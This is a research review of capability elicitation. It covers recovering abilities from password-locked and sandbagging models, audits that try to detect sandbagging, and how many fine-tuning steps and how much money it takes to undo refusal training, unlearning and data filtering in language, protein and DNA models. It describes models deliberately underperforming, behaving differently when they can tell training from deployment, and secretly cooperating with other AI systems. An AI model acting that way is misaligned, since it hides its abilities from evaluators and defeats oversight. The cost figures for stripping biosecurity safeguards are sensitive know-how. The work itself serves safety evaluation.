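Suppose a model scores 20% after training on 100 examples, 28% after 1,000 and 36% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds 8 points. At that rate, reaching 60% would take three more tenfold increases, or 10 million examples. A developer might conclude from this forecast that no attacker could obtain enough data.

Measurement error alone makes this forecast very uncertain. If each score comes from a fresh set of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the gain per tenfold increase in data runs from about 5.3 to 10.7 points. The forecast could then be anywhere from about a million to about a billion examples.

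More questions would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if the curve changes shape. Suppose there is a second way to answer the questions, which requires knowing five particular facts out of 20,000, and each training example teaches one fact at random. After *n* examples, the chance that the model knows all five is

$$\left(1-e^{-n/20{,}000}\right)^5$$

At 10,000 examples this is 0.9%, which would raise the score from 36% to about 36.6%, too small a change to detect on a 500-question test. At 32,000 examples it is 32%, and together with the slow trend it brings the score to about 60%. The forecast of 10 million examples was about 300 times too high.

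This is the coverage process from the teaching example, except that each question now needs several concepts at once. Some of Je and Raffel's real curves have a similar shape. A curve can also level off at 45% and never reach 60%, but overestimating the data requirement is the more dangerous mistake for someone judging whether a model is safe.

### Which forecasts have worked outside their range?

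A formula that fits the data it came from may still fail elsewhere, so tests outside the fitted range are the most useful evidence. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives a law for how much a model's loss on its old data rises during fine-tuning, and tests it on larger models and datasets.

| Forecast | Fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
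| Zhang and colleagues, more data | up to 90,000 to 20 million examples, depending on the task and method | 1.1 to 1.25 times as many | generally small errors in loss |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger model | 1 to 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | large errors in some cases, especially LoRA and prompt tuning on English–Chinese |
| Lin and colleagues | at most 1/512 of the data | all of the data | correlation with actual final performance of 0.46, 0.62 and 0.91 on three datasets |
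| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* | up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens | larger models, 9 and 30 million tokens | accurate, according to the paper |
| Snell and colleagues | weaker saved versions of one model | models with 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | threshold within 0.1 nats |
| Je and Raffel | 30 tasks | 10 further tasks | average error of 0.109 in the area |

Lin and colleagues extrapolated furthest in dataset size, but they aimed to rank models for a given task, which is easier than predicting how many examples one model needs. Most of the other tests concern loss, and even an accurate forecast of loss can mislead because loss can fall without the capability improving. For example, small Qwen models became better at predicting R1's reasoning traces without becoming better at reasoning.

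Only Je and Raffel's method predicts the number of examples needed for a target accuracy, and only up to 5,000 examples. If an evaluator has 30 demonstrations of a long task and wants to know what fine-tuning on 10,000 would do, none of these tests supports such a forecast. Even a perfect forecast would give only *N_A*, so any safety margin based on it would have to allow for better training procedures.

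## How much data recovers a capability that was deliberately hidden?

When training fails to improve a model's score, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or the training was poor, because nobody knows how well the model could do. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They know how the model scores when the ability isn't hidden, so they can measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

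The experiments also simulate how a capability might be hidden in practice. A developer might hide a dangerous capability from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A model might also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, a password-locked model imitates a much weaker one. The password gives no help with the task, so the model's score with it shows what the model could do all along. *Rₙ* is the share of the hidden ability that training on *n* examples recovers, on a scale from 0 at the locked model's score to 1 at its score with the password.

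### From one demonstration to a few hundred labels

Greenblatt and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters and four main tasks: writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Without the password, the models imitated older models from the Pythia family. GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations for code and math, and the other two tasks came with reference answers. The researchers trained the models on the same few demonstrations many times.

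On the tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On every task except MMLU, 512 demonstrations did little better than four.

The curve was flat for code and mathematics because the model had nearly reached its password score, but for code explanations it was flat well below that score. An evaluator who didn't know the password score would have seen no gain between four examples and 512 and might have concluded that the model could do no better. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the hidden behaviour on code explanations partly with a reward-based method, which produced better explanations than the reference answers. When they used samples of that behaviour as demonstrations in place of the reference answers, the model came very close to its password score.

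MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. Memorisation may be the more important reason. Suppose the model only has to choose between a strong way of answering, which always gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6, and a weak way, which always gives it 0.3. Each correct label is twice as likely under the strong way, so ten labels favour it by about 1,000 to 1, and an ideal learner would need only about ten. In ordinary training, the model can also reduce its loss by memorising which letter goes with which question, which doesn't help it answer new ones.

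### Weaker teachers, other subjects and rewards

Good demonstrations may not exist if the hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write them. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below the scores they got with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. They probably did better than Llama 7B because they couldn't fully imitate its errors. No number of Llama 7B demonstrations would raise the models above the level where they stopped, even though four good demonstrations might have been enough.

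Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the evaluation.

Demonstrations from one subject were surprisingly effective at recovering hidden capabilities in another. After training on 512 examples from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics, the models did as well on the others as if they had trained on examples from all of them. Training also carried over between code and mathematics in a model trained to hide both, usually even when each subject had its own password. Results on MMLU varied by subject.

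Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of training on good demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers in all. If a locked model is right 20% of the time, a round contains about 128 right answers, more than enough to fill the training set. If it is right 1% of the time, there are only about six, and the other 58 are wrong answers picked at random. Roughly in line with this, reward-based training recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad at finding solutions.

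### Abilities that are harder to unlock

*The Elicitation Game* tests a wider range of methods on models whose hidden capabilities are harder to elicit. Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit-breaking, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) as well as its answers when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts could still elicit the hidden capability from both password-locked and circuit-broken models. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

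They also tried steering, which typically adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. It failed on the multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model. A year later, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got a different result with a different operation in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They found the direction in which a model's activations differed with and without the hiding, then set the model's position along that direction to its unlocked value.

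In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to the unlocked value at a few well-chosen layers recovered nearly all of it. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. The method recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third.

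So one team's failure with steering showed only the limits of the version it had tried. But Le and colleagues used the password to find the direction in their password-locked models, and a real evaluator wouldn't have it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) makes the same point about methods that rely on the password. It reports that writing the opening of the model's answer for it partly restores the ability without the password. Le and colleagues' method also failed on circuit-broken models, whose later layers undid the change.

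### A model that reasons before answering

Developers now train most leading models to reason at length before they answer, and demonstrations from another model may not suit the way such a model reasons. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests elicitation on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. One team of researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, to give plausible wrong answers. Another team then tried to recover its ability with ten verified answers or with help from a weaker supervisor, which supplied demonstrations and judged the model's work. A news report on the study, The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...*, gives these results:

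| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same ten | failed |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with a weaker model as judge | almost no real improvement |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

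Reinforcement learning on its own failed in two ways. With ten verified answers, the model hardly ever tried a correct solution, so there was little to reward. With a weaker model as judge, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Supervised fine-tuning first, even on poor demonstrations, stopped the model from routinely answering wrongly. It then began to produce good answers, which reinforcement learning could reward.

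These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from later use. When the researchers gave the model cues that distinguished the two, and used Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. The model could answer correctly during training and go back to wrong answers afterwards. Its correct answers left little for training to change.

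Ten demonstrations were enough here partly because someone could produce text for the model to imitate. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* points out that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, in which case nobody could write an ordinary demonstration of the reasoning.

### Can training reveal which models are sandbagging?

If one demonstration greatly improves a model's score, the model may have been hiding a capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this idea in a contest where a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to find the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers were built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained to imitate one with eight billion. The other three were ordinary models, two of which had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant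 to mislead the blue team.

Without training the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. They declared Cedar, a sandbagger, the only model fit for release. They were then allowed to train, and for each test they tried, they fine-tuned the model on a single successful transcript from Claude Opus. Cedar's scores rose above its password scores, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They now classified two of the five models correctly.

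The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of computer security puzzles, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on those. Taylor and colleagues later trained it on them, and one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so *R*₁ was about 2.7. Training can therefore raise a model's score above its password score, which is a ceiling only for the ability that the researchers hid.

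Ordinary models improved too. One of the three, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, so the blue team still suspected it. A small Llama model that the team knew was ordinary also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Under the rules of the contest, a model counted as a sandbagger if its password raised its score by at least 10 points on some test, so an ordinary model's gain could be as large as the smallest password effect that counted as sandbagging. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

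The blue team may have overstated some of the gains, because it saved the model at several points in training and kept the version that improved most on the test. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If ten versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be almost 8 points too high on average. Versions from the same training run have correlated errors, so the actual effect would be smaller. Testing the chosen version on new questions would remove it.

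Taylor and colleagues also ran short of time. They think more training runs would probably have exposed Oak and cleared another ordinary model, though Baobab's gain on the science test would still have looked suspicious. They conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score improved, so gains in ordinary models are welcome.

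Recovering a hidden capability still requires a demonstration of a task on which the model is sandbagging. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, because it was sandbagging on both. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its puzzle score. Oak wasn't sandbagging on those tasks, so training on them did not train it to stop sandbagging on the puzzles. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability may therefore have to write or obtain a demonstration of the dangerous task itself.

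### Are hidden abilities easier to recover than natural ones?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers started with a capable model and hid its ability by fine-tuning. In earlier work on artificial tasks with known rules, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning such a model often leaves the old ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes the model's behaviour. They also found that a few steps of further training can undo the change. If the same is true of password-locked models, the small number of examples needed to recover the ability may mostly reflect how easy it is to remove a wrapper.

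Several results fit this explanation. The sharp threshold that Le and colleagues found looks like a simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues saw small improvements on two of their four tasks even when they trained locked models on a few of the weak model's own poor answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding by Westover and colleagues that training on unrelated answers in pirate-style English was effective at removing sandbagging from test models. Neither kind of training includes good examples of the task, so both probably work by disrupting the hiding.

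Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on hiding the ability after the model has learned it. They trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the functions first and then learned to hide half of them. Others learned to hide them from the start, so there was no earlier unlocked model to return to. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, so late hiding does make recovery easier, but only by a small factor in this toy task. Among models locked by fine-tuning, those trained on more locking data were also harder to unlock.

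However, all of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, even those locked from the start, had practised giving good answers to the same kinds of questions as those in the test. A model with a naturally latent ability may have the necessary knowledge but no practice in using it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such a model may need far more examples, and they consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

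It is unclear from results on ordinary models how much the data needed differs between capabilities that were deliberately hidden and those that weren't. LIMO and s1 used 817 and 1,000 demonstrations to bring out mathematical reasoning, but nobody showed that this many were necessary, and a single problem was enough to improve another model greatly. Oak is a closer comparison. It gained 35 points from one demonstration, and about 22 of those were beyond what the password released. So some ability that nobody had deliberately hidden seems to have come out just as easily, unless the demonstration taught the model something new, such as how to use the tools.

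Deliberate hiding can also make an ability harder to recover than one that is naturally latent. Unlike an ordinary model, a sandbagging model might behave differently in training to keep its ability hidden, as gpt-oss-120b did when it had the right cues. The counts from locked models therefore can't set an upper or lower bound on the data needed to recover a naturally latent ability, and they are even less informative about abilities that a developer has removed or that the model never learned. They are more useful for checking an evaluator's methods. A procedure that can't recover an ability from a lightly locked model provides little assurance when it finds nothing in an ordinary one.

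## How much training restores knowledge that was unlearned or filtered out?

Developers who publish a model's weights have three main ways to keep dangerous knowledge from its users. Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. Data filtering removes the relevant documents from the pretraining data. Anyone with the weights can try to reverse these safeguards by fine-tuning, and researchers judge them by how much training that takes.

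Refusal training should take little fine-tuning to undo, because the model still has the knowledge and only needs to start using it. Filtering should take more, because fine-tuning has to teach what pretraining left out. Unlearning could fall anywhere in between, depending on whether it erases the knowledge or only stops the model from using it.

### Safeguards added after pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning. It concluded that fine-tuning could consistently undo these safeguards within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. A step is one update of the model's weights, using one batch of text.

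That conclusion rests on experiments from 2024 and 2025, but newer evidence is consistent with it. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing safeguards of this kind. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, still say that a few hundred steps can undo refusal training or unlearning, though they cite some of the same experiments. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team tested several recent open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gives no number of steps, but her account suggests that refusal training hasn't become much harder to undo.

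### Why unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place

A model that fails every question on a subject after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts, then ask about others that can't be inferred from the first. They ask about different facts because the fine-tuning could have simply retaught the ones it included. They found that training on some of the facts restored others.

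Suppose a model once knew the answers to 200 unrelated questions with four options each, and after unlearning it scores 25%, the same as guessing. Someone trains it on 100 of the answers, and it then scores 80% on the other 100. Scoring 80% takes about one bit of information per question, or roughly 100 bits in all. The training examples contained none of those bits, so they must have been in the weights all along. (The figures are illustrative.)

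The test needs questions that a model can't answer well by guessing. Giving the same training to a model that never knew the facts is a useful check. If that model improves as much, the gain came from practice with the question format. Failing to recover the second group of facts would prove less than recovering them, since another training method might still bring them back.

O'Brien and colleagues have similar evidence from a different kind of training. They suppressed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's activations, and then fine-tuned it on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the subject. The circuit-breaking quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning didn't teach the biology to models that had never seen it in pretraining, so the text can't have supplied the knowledge.

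This is less surprising given how circuit-breaking works. O'Brien and colleagues applied it by training LoRAs at six of the model's layers. These small additions diverted the model's processing but left its original weights, and everything stored in them, intact. Unlearning methods that change the original weights could in principle remove more. But they usually train a model to behave differently on a sample of texts, and a small change in how the model uses its knowledge can achieve that without erasing any of it.

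### Filtering a language model's pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, included more scientific and instructional material. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions.

The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the second stage and restored many of them, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Even the most compute-intensive filter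 that O'Brien and colleagues tried added less than 1% to the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Each question has four options, and a model can answer many of them correctly without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions when they saw only the options, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model sees one answer at a time, and they compared the probabilities it gave to each.

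| Model | 868 harder questions | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. Filtering therefore removed nearly all of the measured knowledge when the model had to judge each answer separately, but only about half when it could compare the answers. This may be because the remaining multiple-choice questions contain clues. Anthropic got a broadly similar result with its own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance.

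O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the text included papers used to write the questions. They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training throughout. Maiwald and colleagues, citing the same result, say that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Both descriptions could be right if the scores rose slowly and only reached the unfiltered model's level near the end. The 10,000-step figure applies to one set of training methods, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better.

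Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the separate-answer test, so full recovery meant regaining those 11 points. Expert knowledge is a much higher target, and the experiment doesn't show how much training a filtered model would need to reach it.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering failed a simpler test that involved no training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still read and use facts they had never learned.

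Models with circuit-breaking mostly failed these questions even when given an abstract containing the answer, and combining circuit-breaking with filtering protected better than either method alone. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, so could the user, and the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for simple factual questions, but weaker if the user can find the papers and needs help understanding them or combining them into a plan.

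Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text from the pretraining data, the models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. If so, filtering probably can't remove a broad skill such as programming or careful reasoning either.

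### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein language model learns to predict letters hidden during training. Developers often filter viruses out of the training data, because the models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (the severity of the disease a virus causes). They applied it to Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. According to the summary of this work in *The Limits of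 Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025), fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version on a small set of related viruses induced the target capability in 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, a high-end processor.

Some of the information may have survived the filtering. Wei, Che and colleagues trained simple linear probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activations without changing its weights. They concluded that the activations may already contain signals relevant to misuse. If so, a low score based on the model's ordinary outputs would understate what it had learned.

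The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an assessment of filtering in open protein models on 26 October 2026. It found filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, report detailed results from what appears to be the same study.

The experiment used protein models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on about 49.5 million sequences and others on filtered versions of that dataset. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences. The widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the sequences. A filtered model counted as recovered when it matched the performance of the unfiltered model of the same size.

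Filtering hurt the larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues ranked mutations by the effects each model predicted and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.124 in the largest. In the smaller models the change wasn't statistically significant. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. But one virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so we can infer little about most other families from the average.

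Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The table shows how much training the model with the widest filter needed to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The sequence-prediction results are for the group of viruses on which performance recovered most slowly. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, the dollar figures assume $4 per hour for an H100, and the token counts are calculated from the compute.

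| Parameters | Sequence prediction, exaFLOPs | Cost | Tokens | Mutation effects, exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | up to 0.13 billion | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 4.8–7.1 |

Each range covers the gap between two tests of the model during training. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed to restore the knowledge could become a real obstacle for much larger models, since it rises with model size. That may be too hopeful. The token ranges for the two largest models overlap completely, so the larger one may need more compute only because it uses more to process each token. A much larger model would also take far more compute to train in the first place, and its users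 would probably have bigger budgets.

They trained only one model for each size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also tried only one kind of fine-tuning and think more efficient attacks may exist.

### The same cost, with different verdicts

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a success, while Maiwald and colleagues say it isn't durable. Most of this disagreement disappears when we compare their results on how much training it takes to restore the filtered knowledge.

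| Safeguard | Steps to undo it | Tokens | Processor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or unlearning | up to several hundred | varied | negligible |
| Filtering, 6.9-billion-parameter language model | up to 10,000 | up to 305 million | about $50 |
| Filtering, 3-billion-parameter protein model | 3,000–5,000 | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
| Filtering, 7-billion-parameter DNA model | 50 | — | under $4 |

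The $50 figure is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for a single run of the language-model attack. Attacking the protein model cost about as much and took several times as many tokens. Filtering is a large improvement over the earlier safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues instead compare it with what an attacker could afford, and $79 is very little. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the tokens in pretraining. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case has a margin for additional training of 10% of pretraining compute, which would allow about 180 times as many tokens.

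The DNA model does look different, for several possible reasons. One is that the target for full recovery is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues point out, in discussing another fine-tuning experiment on Evo 2, that nobody knows how well the model would have done without filtering. A large improvement in 50 steps may therefore fall short of full recovery. The average can also hide how quickly particular abilities return. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, performance on influenza A, and on human-infecting viruses that aren't on official lists of dangerous pathogens, recovered by the first test, for about $2 or less. Recovery cost about $4 to $6 for the other listed pathogens and around $15 for the slowest group.

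Biological sequences may also be easier to relearn than separate facts. Related viruses have similar sequences because they share an ancestor, so learning about one can help with another. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* also raises this possibility. By contrast, one experiment's result usually can't be worked out from another's. In terms of the simplified models of learning described earlier, a group of related viruses is closer to a single rule with variations than to the *K* separate items that a list of facts resembles.

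It is uncertain how far learning about one virus carries over to others. Wei, Siegel and Henderson found that it carried over between related viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families had little effect on the model's predictions for the remaining families, which suggests that little carries over between distant ones. However, when they trained a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved, so the filtered one remained behind.

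### Which unit measures an outsider's cost?

Steps are the least useful unit for measuring training because the number needed to cover the same data depends on the batch size. One step covered about 30,000 tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack and about 262,000, almost nine times as many, in the protein experiments.

Tokens are better for comparing runs on the same model, but a token of English and an amino acid carry different amounts of information. Token counts also don't distinguish repeated text from new text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on their text twice, so the 305 million tokens came from a text about half that long.

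Dollar costs are comparable across models of different sizes, though compute prices change and the usual figures include only the final run. An outsider would probably need several attempts, but even 20 failed runs at $79 each would add only about $1,600. An individual could afford that, so for models of this size, the cost of compute is unlikely to stop anyone who has the data and the skill.

The data may be a much bigger expense. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers that someone else had already collected. They report that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that good fine-tuning data on a dangerous subject could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. For the protein models, most of the relevant data are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding them. Because a single dollar figure can't cover both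 situations, it would be more informative to report separately the compute, the number of distinct examples, and the cost of obtaining those examples.

### A delay or a barrier?

If the weights and the missing data are both public, filtering mostly just delays adversaries. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters them in practice but does not block them. Restoring the filtered knowledge to the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or perhaps two hours on a machine with eight or more.

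The delay is longer for someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. GovAI notes that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but coding agents can now do more of the work. In a related study, AISI tested whether leading coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, withholding a tool protects less than it used to, and the need for skill in fine-tuning a filtered model may be disappearing too.

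The delay also applies only to the first person to do the fine-tuning. Once somebody publishes the fine-tuned weights, everyone else can download them and recover the knowledge with almost no effort or expense.

Filtering could be a real barrier if the missing data were hard to obtain. More than 100 researchers have proposed restricting access to a narrow range of new and sensitive pathogen data, according to a news report, Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues' results give this idea some support, because their models needed data from a virus family to predict that family well. But restrictions on new data wouldn't remove data that is already public, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson's results suggest that data on close relatives may sometimes be enough.

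The strength of such a barrier would depend on how little data an attacker needed. O'Brien and colleagues' 24,453 papers were enough for a demanding test, but they weren't chosen to be the smallest useful set. A few hundred well-chosen documents might restore much of the knowledge that matters for one task. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into a dangerous dataset affects the results of fine-tuning on it, and they leave this to future work.

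## When does failed fine-tuning show that a model lacks a capability?

Suppose a team fine-tunes one of the filtered models on 300 biology papers instead of 24,453, and it still fails the test. The model may lack the ability, but the team may also have picked the wrong papers, stopped too early or used a poor training method. To get from "we trained it on the task and it still failed" to "it cannot do the task", the team needs at least four premises:

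- Whatever holds the model back on the test also holds it back on the training examples, so training has a chance to correct it.
- The demonstrations or rewards favour the model's best performance over a worse one.
- If a better way of doing the task would lower the loss or raise the reward, training finds it.
- Nobody who later gets hold of the model will use a better procedure than the team did.

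Redwood Research analyses versions of the first three in detail, and treats the fourth as a separate problem.

### Limits on people and limits on the model

This separation exists because evaluators use fine-tuning to answer two different questions. Redwood Research calls the two uses human-bounding and generalisation-bounding elicitation. The first estimates how dangerous a person could make a model by training it or building tools around it. The second estimates how well the model might perform in real use without that help, because something in the real inputs brings out behaviour that the test didn't.

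One training run can serve both purposes, but a failed run needs different evidence for each. For the first, the team must be as skilled as the attackers it stands in for. It can keep up as methods improve because it can read the same new fine-tuning research. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A modest difference in skill between team and attacker could therefore change the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them.

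For the second question, comparing the people involved doesn't help, because the worry is that the model performs worse on the test than it would elsewhere. The model's answers alone can't settle whether this is happening, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves for an idealised setting. A model that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as though it couldn't, whereas one that can't has to answer both the same way. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. The proof assumes that the model can work out which answers a weaker model would give, which a real model may not be able to do. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so in Mahran's framework it produces a different model, which may not hide what the original hid.

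Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect that fine-tuning will usually stop a model from deliberately underperforming. First, deliberate underperformance needs an extra step, such as reasoning that this is a test and that the model should fail it. Training will probably remove that step if doing so lowers the loss. Second, "don't underperform" is a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough to teach it, as they are for removing refusals. The results on password-locked models mostly fit this argument.

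### How training can miss an ability

The argument fails if the demonstrations show a worse strategy than the model's own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse. Some abilities are also hard for people to demonstrate. Redwood Research imagines a model that identifies who runs an anonymous account from the style of its posts, which a hurried tester probably couldn't do. But people can spend a week preparing an action that the model takes in five minutes, so poor demonstrations may not be a serious obstacle until models are far better than people at the task.

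Fine-tuning on too few examples can miss a capability even if each example is excellent. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on a random five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, there is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set and the model is never trained on it. With thousands of tasks, a random split would probably put similar tasks in both the training and test sets.

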